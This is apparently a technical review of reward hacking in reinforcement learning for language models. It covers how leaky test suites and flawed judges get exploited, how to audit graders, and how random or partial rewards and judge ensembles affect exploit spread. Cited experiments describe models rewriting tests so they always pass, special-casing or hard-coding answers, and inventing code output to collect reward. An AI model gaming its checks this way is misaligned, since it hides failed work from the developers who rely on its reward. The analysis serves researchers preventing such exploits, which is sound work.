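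A grader can have a good Youden's J or a low overall false-positive rate and still accept most wrong programs of one kind. For example, if about 3.4% of wrong programs special-case the tests, a suite that accepts 90% of those and 2% of the rest accepts only 5% of wrong programs overall.

The fullest test of this step is Zhang's comparison of training with MBPP's original tests and training with a stricter set of extra tests, about 105 per task. Zhang used the same tasks and the same five random seeds for both, and repeated the design with two other model families. For the main comparisons, Zhang preregistered the hypotheses and the margin for a meaningful difference before the data existed.

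Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran them on both the original tests and the extra ones. A task's leakiness is the fraction of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. This audit needs one round of sampling and no training. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its later share of rewarded rollouts that were false positives was 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded rollouts on the 77 tasks the audit had flagged and 2.1% on the other 173.

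The audit is weakest on hard tasks, where few of the 16 samples pass. If four pass and none is a false positive, the true leakiness could still be as high as 60%. Programs written during training later exposed leaks in 74 tasks that the audit had marked as clean. But the errors were concentrated enough to make repair practical. Zhang calculates that fixing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of them.

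The oracle also made mistakes, so Zhang sorted the false positives under written rules that a human adjudicator approved. The code was wrong in 47.57% of them, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%, which is wide because the errors cluster by task. The other cases included correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected, inputs that broke the task's rules, differences of convention and programs that ran out of time. An earlier version of the rules had put the share of wrong code at 68.84%. Treating every disagreement with a larger test suite as a grader error will overcount grader errors by about a factor of two.

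A strong language model can do some of this sorting. Zhang asked GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to read the accepted programs without running them. Given one wrong program and one right one from the small trained models, GPT-5.6 rated the wrong one more suspect about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. On wrong programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written itself, its figure fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The two sets of programs differ in more than authorship, so the comparison isn't clean, but the drop is a reason to be careful about using a model as an oracle for a policy of similar ability.

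The share of false positives in Zhang's runs did not grow over 400 steps, which is evidence against the simple idea that a deterministic grader makes the wrong responses it accepts more common. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly hurt the policy's ability. On new tasks, the policy trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the one trained on the extra tests. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5.

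The errors seem to predate training. Zhang sampled the untrained models on 11 of the most persistent error patterns. For 9 of them, the same wrong output was at least as common among programs the tests accepted before training as after. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 verified wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. Larger models on longer tasks might behave differently.

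The record of each systematic error should include how many tasks it affects, because an exploit that works on many tasks spreads more easily than one that works on a single task. If a judge favors responses with headers, or accepts an opening phrase as an answer, a model can exploit that error on every question in the training set.

When a grader gives scores on a scale, a developer can do much of this step without sampling the policy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task on which they could compute the true reward exactly. The policy had to name the features of a request that led a set of access rules to allow or block it. Requests have ten features and only 124,416 possible forms, so a program can check every case to determine which features mattered. They then built flawed versions of the exact grader and audited each one before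 training.

For the audit, they wrote explanations of known quality for 60 requests, including faithful ones, partial ones, ones padded with irrelevant features and ones with the wrong decision. They measured each grader's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half, so a perfect grader has an error of 0. A grader that checked only whether the policy stated the right decision had an error of 0.504, no better than chance. Another grader, which checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, had an error of 0.208, because an explanation that cites every feature always passes. They also recorded whether each grader scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

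They then trained a four-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each grader. The policy began with a true score of 0.731 out of 1, and training on the exact reward raised it to 0.871 on average. The policy trained against the optimistic sufficiency grader learned to cite more and more features. In one run, the grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The grader that checked only the decision soon gave every rollout the maximum score, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

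The run most relevant to judges used a Claude Haiku model as the grader. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to exploit it, because the judge's scores were too high at the start. The audit on the training tasks predicted otherwise, since it found a selection error of only 0.090 and a slightly pessimistic bias. The policy finished at 0.865, level with the exact reward. This was a single run, but it shows that a learned judge that ranks responses well isn't necessarily easy to exploit.

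Across their first set of runs, the loss of true score compared with exact-reward training roughly followed

loss ≈ β · e · u

where e is the selection error on the training tasks and u is the share of training steps in which scores within a group differed. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With e = 0.2 and u = 0.6, that gives a loss of about 0.22 for an optimistic grader and 0.09 for a pessimistic one.

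Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this formula after the runs had finished, and a second implementation gave different coefficients, 0.565 and 0.175. With those coefficients, the same example would lose about 0.07 and 0.02. The ordering was more consistent. Training on the sufficiency grader lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and optimistic graders again did more harm per unit of selection error. The audit is useful for ranking candidate graders but much less useful for predicting the size of the damage.

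### Count how often the policy already produces the exploit

A weakness in a grader has no effect on training until the policy produces an output that exploits it. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' controlled experiments, the damage tracked the exploit's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. Sampling the untrained policy on the training tasks and counting how many outputs use the exploit measures that frequency directly.

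Finding no exploits in an audit is weak evidence that there are none. If 1,000 responses contain no exploit, the true rate could still be 0.3%. Even a short training run of 100 steps with 128 responses each samples 12,800 responses, far more than such an audit. An exploit that the policy uses once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in the audit and a 72% chance of appearing during the run.

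Prime Intellect's keyword experiments show how much the starting rate matters. The model from the "silver" experiment wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward whenever a story contained a chosen word, with a separate run for each word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
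| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Even the rarest word was still becoming more frequent when training stopped. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that a rare exploit just takes longer to learn. The lowest rates are imprecise, however. They exactly match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. If that was the sample size, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

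The growth equation from the previous section roughly fits these times. If the word alone decided the reward (a = 1 and s = 0) and the trainer normalised scores as GRPO does, "copper" should take about 2.3 times as long as "midnight" to reach half of stories. It took 2.5 times as long. By the same scaling, "Tuesday" should need about 57 steps, but it needed more than 100. This underestimate is expected because the equation overstates the early growth of a very rare exploit.

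The difficulty of the intended task also affects how quickly an exploit spreads. In the "silver" experiments, the visible part of the reward came from a list of writing rules. When that part required all the rules, the model almost never earned it, and the word reached half of responses by step 38. When only the easiest rule counted, the model satisfied it from the start, and the word took 47 steps to reach half. When the score was an average over seven rules, the model could improve gradually, and the word took 77 steps.

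Deng and colleagues found chance differences between identical runs, so the gap between 38 and 47 may mean little. The gap between 38 and 77 is harder to attribute to chance. When the intended task gives every response in a group the same score, training can reinforce only the bonus. An estimate of h should therefore come with the policy's honest pass rate on the same tasks, and tasks where that rate is near 0 or 1 need the closest checking.

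Attempts to block an exploit can change the pass rate too. Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which appears in "silver", but this made the visible task harder, and the model exploited the bonus more. Telling the model not to write about metals brought the takeoff forward from step 64 to step 41. The takeoff also came earlier in a three-billion-parameter model, though by less. A developer needs to measure the rates again after any such change.

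The starting frequency depends on what the policy learned before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one holding the problem and the other a test of the answer. A model could solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that it always passed, or change the target number to one it could reach. The tests rewarded all three equally. A separate check, not used in training, measured whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

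Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2%, fewer than 200, cheated. All six still cheated at a rate close to zero when reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B went on to cheat in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

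The cheating solutions entered the data because the researchers kept every solution that passed the tests, which is common practice. So the flawed grader selected the examples from which the policy later learned to exploit it. In further runs, Khalifa and colleagues used fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. Three small models all began cheating later at 5% than at the higher shares. When the researchers removed all cheating examples from the original data and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero throughout, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles.

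A developer who sampled only the policy would have missed this, because the rate before training was close to zero. The oracle should also check the fine-tuning data, which it needs to do only once because the set is fixed. Exploits may also come from earlier reinforcement learning on other tasks. After training on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also cheated more on HumanEval, a public set of programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded answers or used similar tricks rose from 4% to 41%.

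The research group EleutherAI tried using importance sampling to estimate the frequency of exploits too rare to count. The method starts the policy off with reasoning that tends to lead to the exploit, measures how often the exploit follows, and corrects for how unlikely the policy was to begin that way by itself. For example, if the policy would produce a certain opening once in 50,000 attempts and half of the continuations exploit the grader, that opening adds one exploit per 100,000 attempts to the estimate.

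To get plausible openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the policy on exploits with the reasoning left out, then had the copy generate its own reasoning. The group tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using coding problems that each had a known loophole. It trained the model on examples of exploits with supervised fine-tuning, which took less compute than reinforcement learning would have.

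The estimates were far too low early in training, when they mattered most. At the first checkpoint, the true exploit rate was about 0.03%, and the estimate was roughly 100,000 times lower. The estimate came within a factor of about five only when the true rate reached 6.6%. A near-zero estimate from this method is therefore no reassurance about an untrained policy.

The slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints predicted exploits better than their level did. It perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10% of responses from ten in which it didn't. EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test, because most of the ten came from models that had never trained on exploits. Measuring a slope takes several checkpoints, so in practice it requires a short pilot run.

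EleutherAI attributes the low estimates to openings that all steered the policy towards deliberate cheating, when most early exploits did not begin that way. Of the 56 exploits observed at one early checkpoint, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in the reasoning. Searching the reasoning for such words would have missed most of these exploits, so exploits should be counted by checking each response with the oracle.

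## What happens when verdicts are random

Randomness in a grader can affect all responses or only the exploit. A faulty machine that flips one verdict in five affects honest and special-cased programs equally. A judge that catches special-cased tests on only some readings is random only towards the exploit, because it grades honest programs as before. Random flips across all responses slow the reinforcement of an exploit but don't stop it, whereas inconsistent rewards for the exploit alone can lead training to favor honest programs.

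### Flips for everyone and flips for the exploit

Suppose a fault flips each verdict with probability p. A kind of response that used to pass at rate x now passes at rate

x(1 − p) + (1 − x)p = p + (1 − 2p)x

If the grader flips each verdict with probability p = 0.2, an exploit that always passed now passes 80% of the time, and honest attempts that passed 30% of the time now pass 38% of the time. The gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.42, a factor of 1 − 2p = 0.6. Every other gap shrinks by the same factor, so the flips don't change which kind of response earns more on average as long as p is below 0.5. At p = 0.5, everything passes half the time and the verdicts carry no information.

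The exploit still spreads, because whether it grows or shrinks depends only on the sign of a − s. In the growth equation, which also divides by σ, a rare exploit now grows at about 57% of its former speed. Useful learning slows as well.

If the judge accepts the exploit 80% of the time and grades everything else as before, the gap early in training is 0.5, slightly larger than the 0.42 under uniform flips. The two cases differ more later, when honest attempts have improved. The table assumes that the grader judges honest attempts correctly apart from any flips.

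| Grader | Gap a − s when 30% of honest attempts are right | Gap when 90% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the exploit | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| Always accepts it, then flips 20% of all verdicts | +0.42 | +0.06 |
| Accepts the exploit 80% of the time | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| Accepts the exploit 20% of the time | −0.10 | −0.70 |

Uniform random flips lower the maximum pass rate for honest work as well as the exploit's pass rate. Perfect honest attempts would pass 80% of the time, exactly as often as the exploit, so honest work could match the exploit but never pass more often. A developer who adds random flips to an exploitable test suite therefore makes its verdicts noisier without ever making honest work the better-rewarded strategy.

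Verdicts can vary on exploits while staying steady on honest work when the grader detects an exploit only some of the time. Such graders include a judge that reads the code, a freshly drawn set of tests or an imperfect monitor. Raising a judge's temperature doesn't reliably have this effect, since its verdicts on honest work may become less steady too. Regrading known exploits and honest attempts separately shows whether the acceptance rate has changed for exploits, honest work or both.

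### Rewarding a keyword every time

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check the answers exactly. They then planted errors in the checker and trained two models that had not yet been taught to follow instructions, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem, and most runs lasted 500 steps. They chose the difficulty so that the models started with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% with an accurate grader.

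Some of the planted errors were random, with the grader accepting 20% or 50% of wrong answers or rejecting 20% or 50% of right ones. Others were systematic, such as accepting any response that contained the word "Certainly" or "python". The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct (pass@1) on 500 new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
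| Untrained model, for comparison | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
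| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. Keyword errors lowered it by 21 to 85 points, and the "python" grader left both models far worse than before training. The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training methods and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

Both keywords received the same reward, yet "Certainly" only stalled learning. Egashira and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. A policy trained on "Certainly" started its responses with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Once nearly every response contained the word, every response in a group scored 1 and the policy had nothing left to learn from. A policy trained on "python" changed its whole way of answering. It wrote Python-like code and then made up the output of running it. It reported −33.054 for the sum above,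 whose answer is 79.637.

They measure this difference with a quantity called conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is the average advantage that the responses containing t would receive from a perfect grader:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage computed from true correctness. If one answer in a group of four is right, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the three wrong ones get −0.58 each. A phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58 in that group.

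Egashira and colleagues then rewarded OLMo for a range of three-word phrases, with a separate run for each. They took phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses and trained on all 30 suitable ones with positive conditional advantage and about a quarter of the 119 with negative. Four of them show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Share correct after training |
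|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that tend to accompany right answers led to a plateau whether they were common or less common, while phrases that tend to accompany wrong answers were harmful only when they were common. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" repeatedly copied the prompt, while the one rewarded for "let me verify" stopped using the phrase and learned arithmetic almost normally.

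That last result is a problem for the a > s rule. The grader accepted "let me verify" every time, so a was 1, while s started near 0.2. By the rule, the phrase should have spread. The rule assumes that raising the probability of one class has no side effects on the others, but in a real network it can. Correct answers without the phrase earned the same reward and outnumbered the responses that had it, so reinforcing them probably made the phrase less likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* calls this kind of effect negative leakage, but Egashira and colleagues did not measure it. The rule is more reliable when a trick is already fairly common or when few honest responses succeed.

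A grader's initial error rate also did not reliably predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near-misses by accepting only those on one side of the right answer. This grader made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the policy to consistently over- or underestimate. A planted error involving "python" had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never produced the word in training, and the model's learning curve matched the one from training with the accurate grader.

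### Rewarding the keyword only some of the time

An appendix to the same study contains the most direct test so far of whether irregular payment weakens an exploit. Egashira and colleagues kept the keyword rules but applied them with a probability below 100%, and graded everything else as before. This is exploit-specific randomness. They report training curves for the following results:

| How often the grader pays for "python" | Outcome |
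|---|---|
| 100% | Training collapses to almost no correct answers |
| 80% | Long delay but no full collapse. Qwen's accuracy first falls, then recovers from about step 100 to a level below normal |
| 50% | The model does not exploit the rule, and learning is close to normal with a slight delay |

Training also improved as "Certainly" and near-miss answers were rewarded less often. The experiment is strong evidence that the acceptance rate matters, but it changes both how regularly these answers are rewarded and their average reward.

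The order of the outcomes agrees with the a > s rule, but the details at 50% need explaining. About 20% of honest answers were right at the start, so an exploit that is rewarded half the time should beat them. In a group of four with one "python" response and three others that each pass 20% of the time, the exploit's expected advantage is about +1.33 if the grader always rewards it, +0.99 if it does so 80% of the time and +0.50 if it does so half the time. All three are positive, so the exploit should have spread at first in every run.

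One possible answer is that honest accuracy rose too quickly. Suppose it rises linearly from 0.2 to 0.9 over the run. At a 50% reward rate, a − s is positive for only the first 43% of the rise and averages −0.05. At 80% it is positive for the first 86% and averages +0.25, and at 100% it averages +0.45. An early gain at 50% could therefore disappear before the exploit became common. This is only a sketch, since real accuracy curves are not straight lines and a spreading exploit would slow the rise.

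The trigger may also have been rare. An exploit spreads slowly when few responses use it, which would give honest work more time to overtake it. Egashira and colleagues don't state how often the untrained models wrote "python". The models must have written it sometimes, because the run with full reward collapsed, but the collapse doesn't show how often. Both explanations fit the evidence, and neither has been tested directly. Plotting the share of "python" responses and the accuracy of the remaining responses at each step would show whether the exploit rose and then fell or never rose.

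Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to low conditional advantage. Egashira and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and by their definition it cannot be sufficient. They compute conditional advantage from true correctness, so for the untrained model it is the same whether the grader rewards "python" always or half the time. Low conditional advantage could still contribute. Improving arithmetic can suppress a rewarded phrase, as happened with "Let me verify". When the grader rewards "python" only half the time, the direct push toward it is about three-eighths as strong as at full reward, so the suppression might outweigh it. This explanation is also conjecture.

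Rewarding the exploit only some of the time also limits the damage when the policy keeps using the trigger, provided that a response containing the trigger can also be correct. This effect seems underrated. A correct response that contains "python" always passes, because the underlying checker accepts it, while a wrong one passes only with the stated probability. If every response contained the word, the grader would behave like one with a random false-positive rate of 100%, 80% or 50%, and Youden's J would be 0, 0.2 or 0.5. At 100% the policy could learn nothing more about arithmetic. At 80% it could learn slowly, which fits Qwen's partial recovery, and at 50% it could learn well. In the experiment with random errors, Qwen lost only 3.4 points at a 50% false-positive rate. Partial reward wouldn't help with the special-cased `second_largest`, because a program of that kind can't be correct.

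### What random verdicts cost

Most studies of random verdicts start with an accurate checker and randomly flip its output. They contain no exploit, so they measure only how much the flipped verdicts impair honest learning, and their results differ sharply.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that training can tolerate many wrong rewards. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards of all four rollouts for a chosen share of questions. With 40% of questions flipped, the best score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 72.02%, against 75.85% with accurate rewards and about 5% before training. At 50%, training failed, as expected when the reward is pure chance. But Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to zero with only 30% of questions flipped, when J was still 0.4.

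They explain Qwen's tolerance by saying that a wrong answer can still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding it does little harm. To test this, they stopped checking answers and gave a small reward for each of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy reached 70.21%, then fell because the model kept revisiting finished solutions until it ran out of space to state an answer. The phrase reward was a deterministic, exploitable grader that appeared to work very well at first. The high peak also suggests that much of the skill was in the model before training. Gupta and Joshi cite another reason to be cautious about Qwen's scores. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the Qwen model had probably seen the problems before.

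Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared flips that reversed the scores of a whole group of rollouts with flips that hit single rollouts. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems from MBPP, using groups of 16 and drawing new flips each time a problem came up. Whole-group flips lowered the best score by at most one point at flip rates up to 20%, and by 2.0 points at 30%. Single-rollout flips lowered it by 3.6 points at a 10% rate. The confidence intervals are wide, and the runs with single-rollout flips used only two seeds, but GLM4 9B showed a similar gap. The result contradicts Lv and colleagues, who flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single outputs to have minimal effect on final performance.

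Shared flips do little harm because of how the advantage is calculated. Reversing every score in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage over many groups is (1 − 2p)A, which points the right way for any p below 0.5. If all 16 programs are correct, reversing their scores gives 16 zeros and no update, so shared flips barely disturb a policy that has nearly mastered the task. With independent flips at a 10% rate, however, 81% of groups containing 16 correct programs would include at least one false rejection. If there is exactly one, that program gets an advantage of −3.87 despite being correct. These errors average out over many groups, but each makes the update less accurate, and a run of limited length may not have enough groups for that.

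In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) report the largest losses. They trained several small models, mostly with Dr. GRPO, and flipped individual verdicts at separate rates for wrong and right answers. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives (J = 0.3), Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points on competition mathematics, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2.

| Study | What each flip reverses | Setting | Loss in points |
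|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All rollouts for a question | 40% flips, Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 3.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues | All rollouts in a group | 30% flips, Qwen3 8B, Python | 2.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | One rollout | 10% flips, Qwen3 8B, Python | 3.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | One rollout | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives, Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 0.2 |
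| El Mansouri and colleagues | One rollout | Same rates, Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 27.4 |

El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles if the method penalises drift from the starting model. In their model, the final accuracy P solves

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − P₀)/P₀) · exp(−J / (β√(F(1 − F)))))

where P₀ is the starting accuracy, β is the weight of the penalty and F is the rate at which the grader accepts responses. A smaller J weakens the exponential term and so lowers P.

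The theorem gives the direction of the effect but does not explain the size of the losses. Gupta and Joshi trained with β = 0.01. Since √(F(1 − F)) is at most 0.5, the exponent at J = 0.3 is −60 or lower, and P is practically 1 with or without noise. The short runs and the lack of clipping are more likely explanations. In a separate 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, adding standard clipping raised accuracy by about 6 to 7 points at each of three noise levels. Lv and colleagues used clipping and no drift penalty, as did Plesner and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi point to the same differences in set-up, but nobody has compared the three designs directly.

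El Mansouri and colleagues correct for random noise by estimating the false-positive and false-negative rates on labelled examples and rescaling the rewards accordingly. This raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.84% to 71.04% on grade-school mathematics with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. Rescaling does nothing against an exploit. In the earlier example with 20% flips, it turns acceptance rates of 0.8 and 0.38 back into 1 and 0.3, which restores the exploit's full lead.

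Grading errors that stay fixed do more harm than random flips that change. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time the question returns, as a leaky test suite does. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy declined consistently as the share of wrong references rose, by 8.6 points on MATH-500 when all of them were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced right answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of references replaced, while Llama's performance declined from 50%. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, so it was learning the wrong answers.

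### Whether irregular rewards make an exploit harder to remove

Animal experiments suggest an objection to this. Once the food stops, a rat that was fed for only some of its lever presses usually keeps pressing longer than one that was fed for every press. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement effect. If language models behaved the same way, a judge that rewards an exploit only some of the time might produce a habit that is rarer but lasts longer after the developer fixes the judge.

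No published experiment appears to have tested whether irregular rewards change how quickly a language model abandons an exploit. Egashira and colleagues varied how often the grader gave rewards but did not stop the rewards afterwards. A proper test would train two policies to the same exploit rate, one with regular and one with irregular rewards, then switch both to a grader that rejects the exploit and measure how quickly the exploit rate falls.

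GRPO's mechanics give little reason to expect the effect. A common explanation for the animal result is that an animal used to gaps between rewards takes longer to notice that the rewards have stopped. GRPO keeps no record of past rewards except in the policy's weights and, briefly, in the running averages the optimiser uses to smooth its steps. Two policies with the same weights would respond almost identically to the repaired grader, whatever their histories.

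The grader's past verdicts do affect how far the exploit has spread by the time of the repair. In the same number of steps, an exploit that the grader always accepts gets closer to 100% of rollouts than one it accepts only some of the time, so it should usually be harder to remove. If the repaired grader never accepts the exploit, the growth equation implies that a policy using it in 99.9% of rollouts takes about three times as long to fall to half as one using it in 99%.

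Methods with a learned critic are a possible exception. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that Lv and colleagues used, a second network called the critic predicts the reward, and training reinforces responses whose reward exceeds the prediction. If the exploit had always been rewarded, the critic would predict a reward of 1 for it, so the first attempt to receive 0 would fall short by 1. If the exploit had been rewarded half the time, the critic would predict 0.5, and the same zero would count only half as much against the exploit until the critic caught up. This could delay the exploit's decline, though probably not for long.

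A model can also keep using an exploit because it remembers using it earlier in the conversation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had three models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row. The models could see a record of earlier games, and they could find and use a hidden solution. Once a model had cheated in one game, it almost always cheated again in later ones. The models' weights did not change, so they kept cheating because of what they had just read and done. A model that can see its own record might also keep using a trick that has worked only sometimes, but the experiment did not vary how reliably cheating worked.

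Regularity can also matter in GRPO because GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. A grader that gives the exploit half a point every time produces the same average reward as one that gives it a full point half the time. But in a group of four where the other three attempts fail, the division gives the regular half point the maximum advantage of +1.73 every time, while the irregular full point gets +1.73 half the time and 0 otherwise. If the other attempts each pass 20% of the time, the exploit's expected advantage is +0.96 with regular half points and +0.50 with irregular full points. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, gives both the same expected advantage.

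## Using several graders at once

A developer who uses an ensemble of several judges needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one reward. The rule determines whether the ensemble is consistent, because the same judges can give an exploit part of the reward every time, all of it some of the time, all of it every time, or nothing.

### Five judges and one exploit

Suppose five judges grade the special-cased `second_largest`. Each judge always repeats its own verdict, and three of them wrongly pass the program. Averaging the verdicts gives the program 0.6 every time, a majority vote gives it 1 every time, and a rule that requires all five to pass it gives it 0 every time. If the developer instead draws one judge at random for each rollout, the score varies, and the program gets 1 on 60% of gradings and 0 on the others.

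The exploit spreads when its reward a exceeds the other rollouts' reward s, and the rule for combining the judges' verdicts affects both. To calculate s, suppose the judges reject every wrong honest attempt, and each judge independently makes the mistake of rejecting 10% of right ones. For the averaging rule, a and s are average rewards instead of acceptance rates.

| Rule | Reward for the exploit | Average reward for a right honest attempt | Share of honest attempts that must be right to stop the exploit |
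|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 0.6 every time | 0.90 | 67% |
| One judge drawn at random | 1 on 60% of gradings | 0.90 | 67% |
| Majority | 1 every time | 0.99 | No share is enough |
| At least four of five | 0 every time | 0.92 | The exploit never spreads |
| All five | 0 every time | 0.59 | The exploit never spreads |

Majority voting does worst here. It raises the exploit's acceptance rate from 60% under a random draw to 100%, so honest work can never earn a higher reward. If the program fooled only two judges, the majority would reject it, while averaging the scores would still give it a reward of 0.4. A voting threshold can therefore make a partial weakness complete or remove it, depending on whether one more judge is fooled.

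Requiring a unanimous vote blocks the exploit as long as one judge rejects it, but it also rejects 41% of correct honest attempts. By Rad and colleagues' equation, learning then takes about 1.7 times as long as with a perfect grader. Requiring four votes out of five rejects only 8% of correct honest attempts and still blocks this exploit, but it would reward the exploit every time if one more judge accepted it.

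These results change if each judge's verdict on the same answer varies between gradings. Suppose each of the five accepts the exploit 60% of the time, independently of the others. The average reward is still 0.6, but the majority now accepts the exploit on 68% of gradings and all five accept it on 8%. Under a unanimity rule, the exploit would still spread on tasks where fewer than about 13% of honest attempts are right, because requiring unanimity also cuts the reward for honest work. Grading known exploits several times with each judge separately shows whether the verdicts vary.

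*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies a compromise that takes the judges' average score and subtracts λ times the variance of their scores. If an exploit fools three of five judges, its votes of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.24. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in one of the paper's experiments, the exploit's reward falls only from 0.6 to 0.48. Reducing it to zero would take λ = 2.5, which would also cut the reward of a correct attempt that one judge rejects from 0.8 to 0.4.

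### Averaging five judges or drawing one

Averaging the graders' scores and drawing one grader at random give the exploit the same expected advantage if the training method only subtracts the group's mean reward, as Dr. GRPO does. In a group of eight, the exploit's advantage is then seven-eighths of its own reward minus one-eighth of the sum of the others' rewards. Its expected advantage depends only on the average of each reward, and the exploit's average reward is 0.6 under both rules. If the other seven attempts each pass 10% of the time, the exploit's expected advantage is +0.44 under either rule.

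GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation breaks the tie, just as it favoured regular half points over irregular full points in the previous section. Under the simplifying assumption that all five judges grade honest attempts correctly, the exploit's expected advantage on the same hard task is +1.76 with averaging and +1.16 with a random draw.

Under GRPO, averaging spreads the exploit faster than a random draw while correct honest attempts are rare, but removes it faster once they appear. In a group with seven exploits and one correct honest attempt, averaging gives the honest attempt a score of 1 and every exploit 0.6, so the honest attempt always gets an advantage of +2.65. With a random draw, several exploits usually pass too, and the honest attempt's advantage is about +0.75 on average.

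Drawing one judge at random also makes the reward vary more. The reward for a single exploit has a standard deviation of 0.49, which falls to about 0.05 for the average over 100 exploits. A single verdict can still matter at the start, because there is a 40% chance that the draw picks a judge that rejects the exploit the first time the policy finds it.

If the policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, drawing one judge at random for each rollout lowers the chance that the exploit is ever rewarded during a run of 12,800 rollouts from 72% to 54%. If the exploit were ten times as common, the run would produce about 13 examples, and at least one would almost certainly be rewarded. Random drawing is therefore weak protection against any exploit that the policy already writes occasionally. Its clearer advantage is that it calls one judge per rollout instead of five.

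### Errors that the judges share

An exploit that fools all five judges gets a reward of 1 under every rule in the table. An ensemble helps only against mistakes that some of its members don't make.

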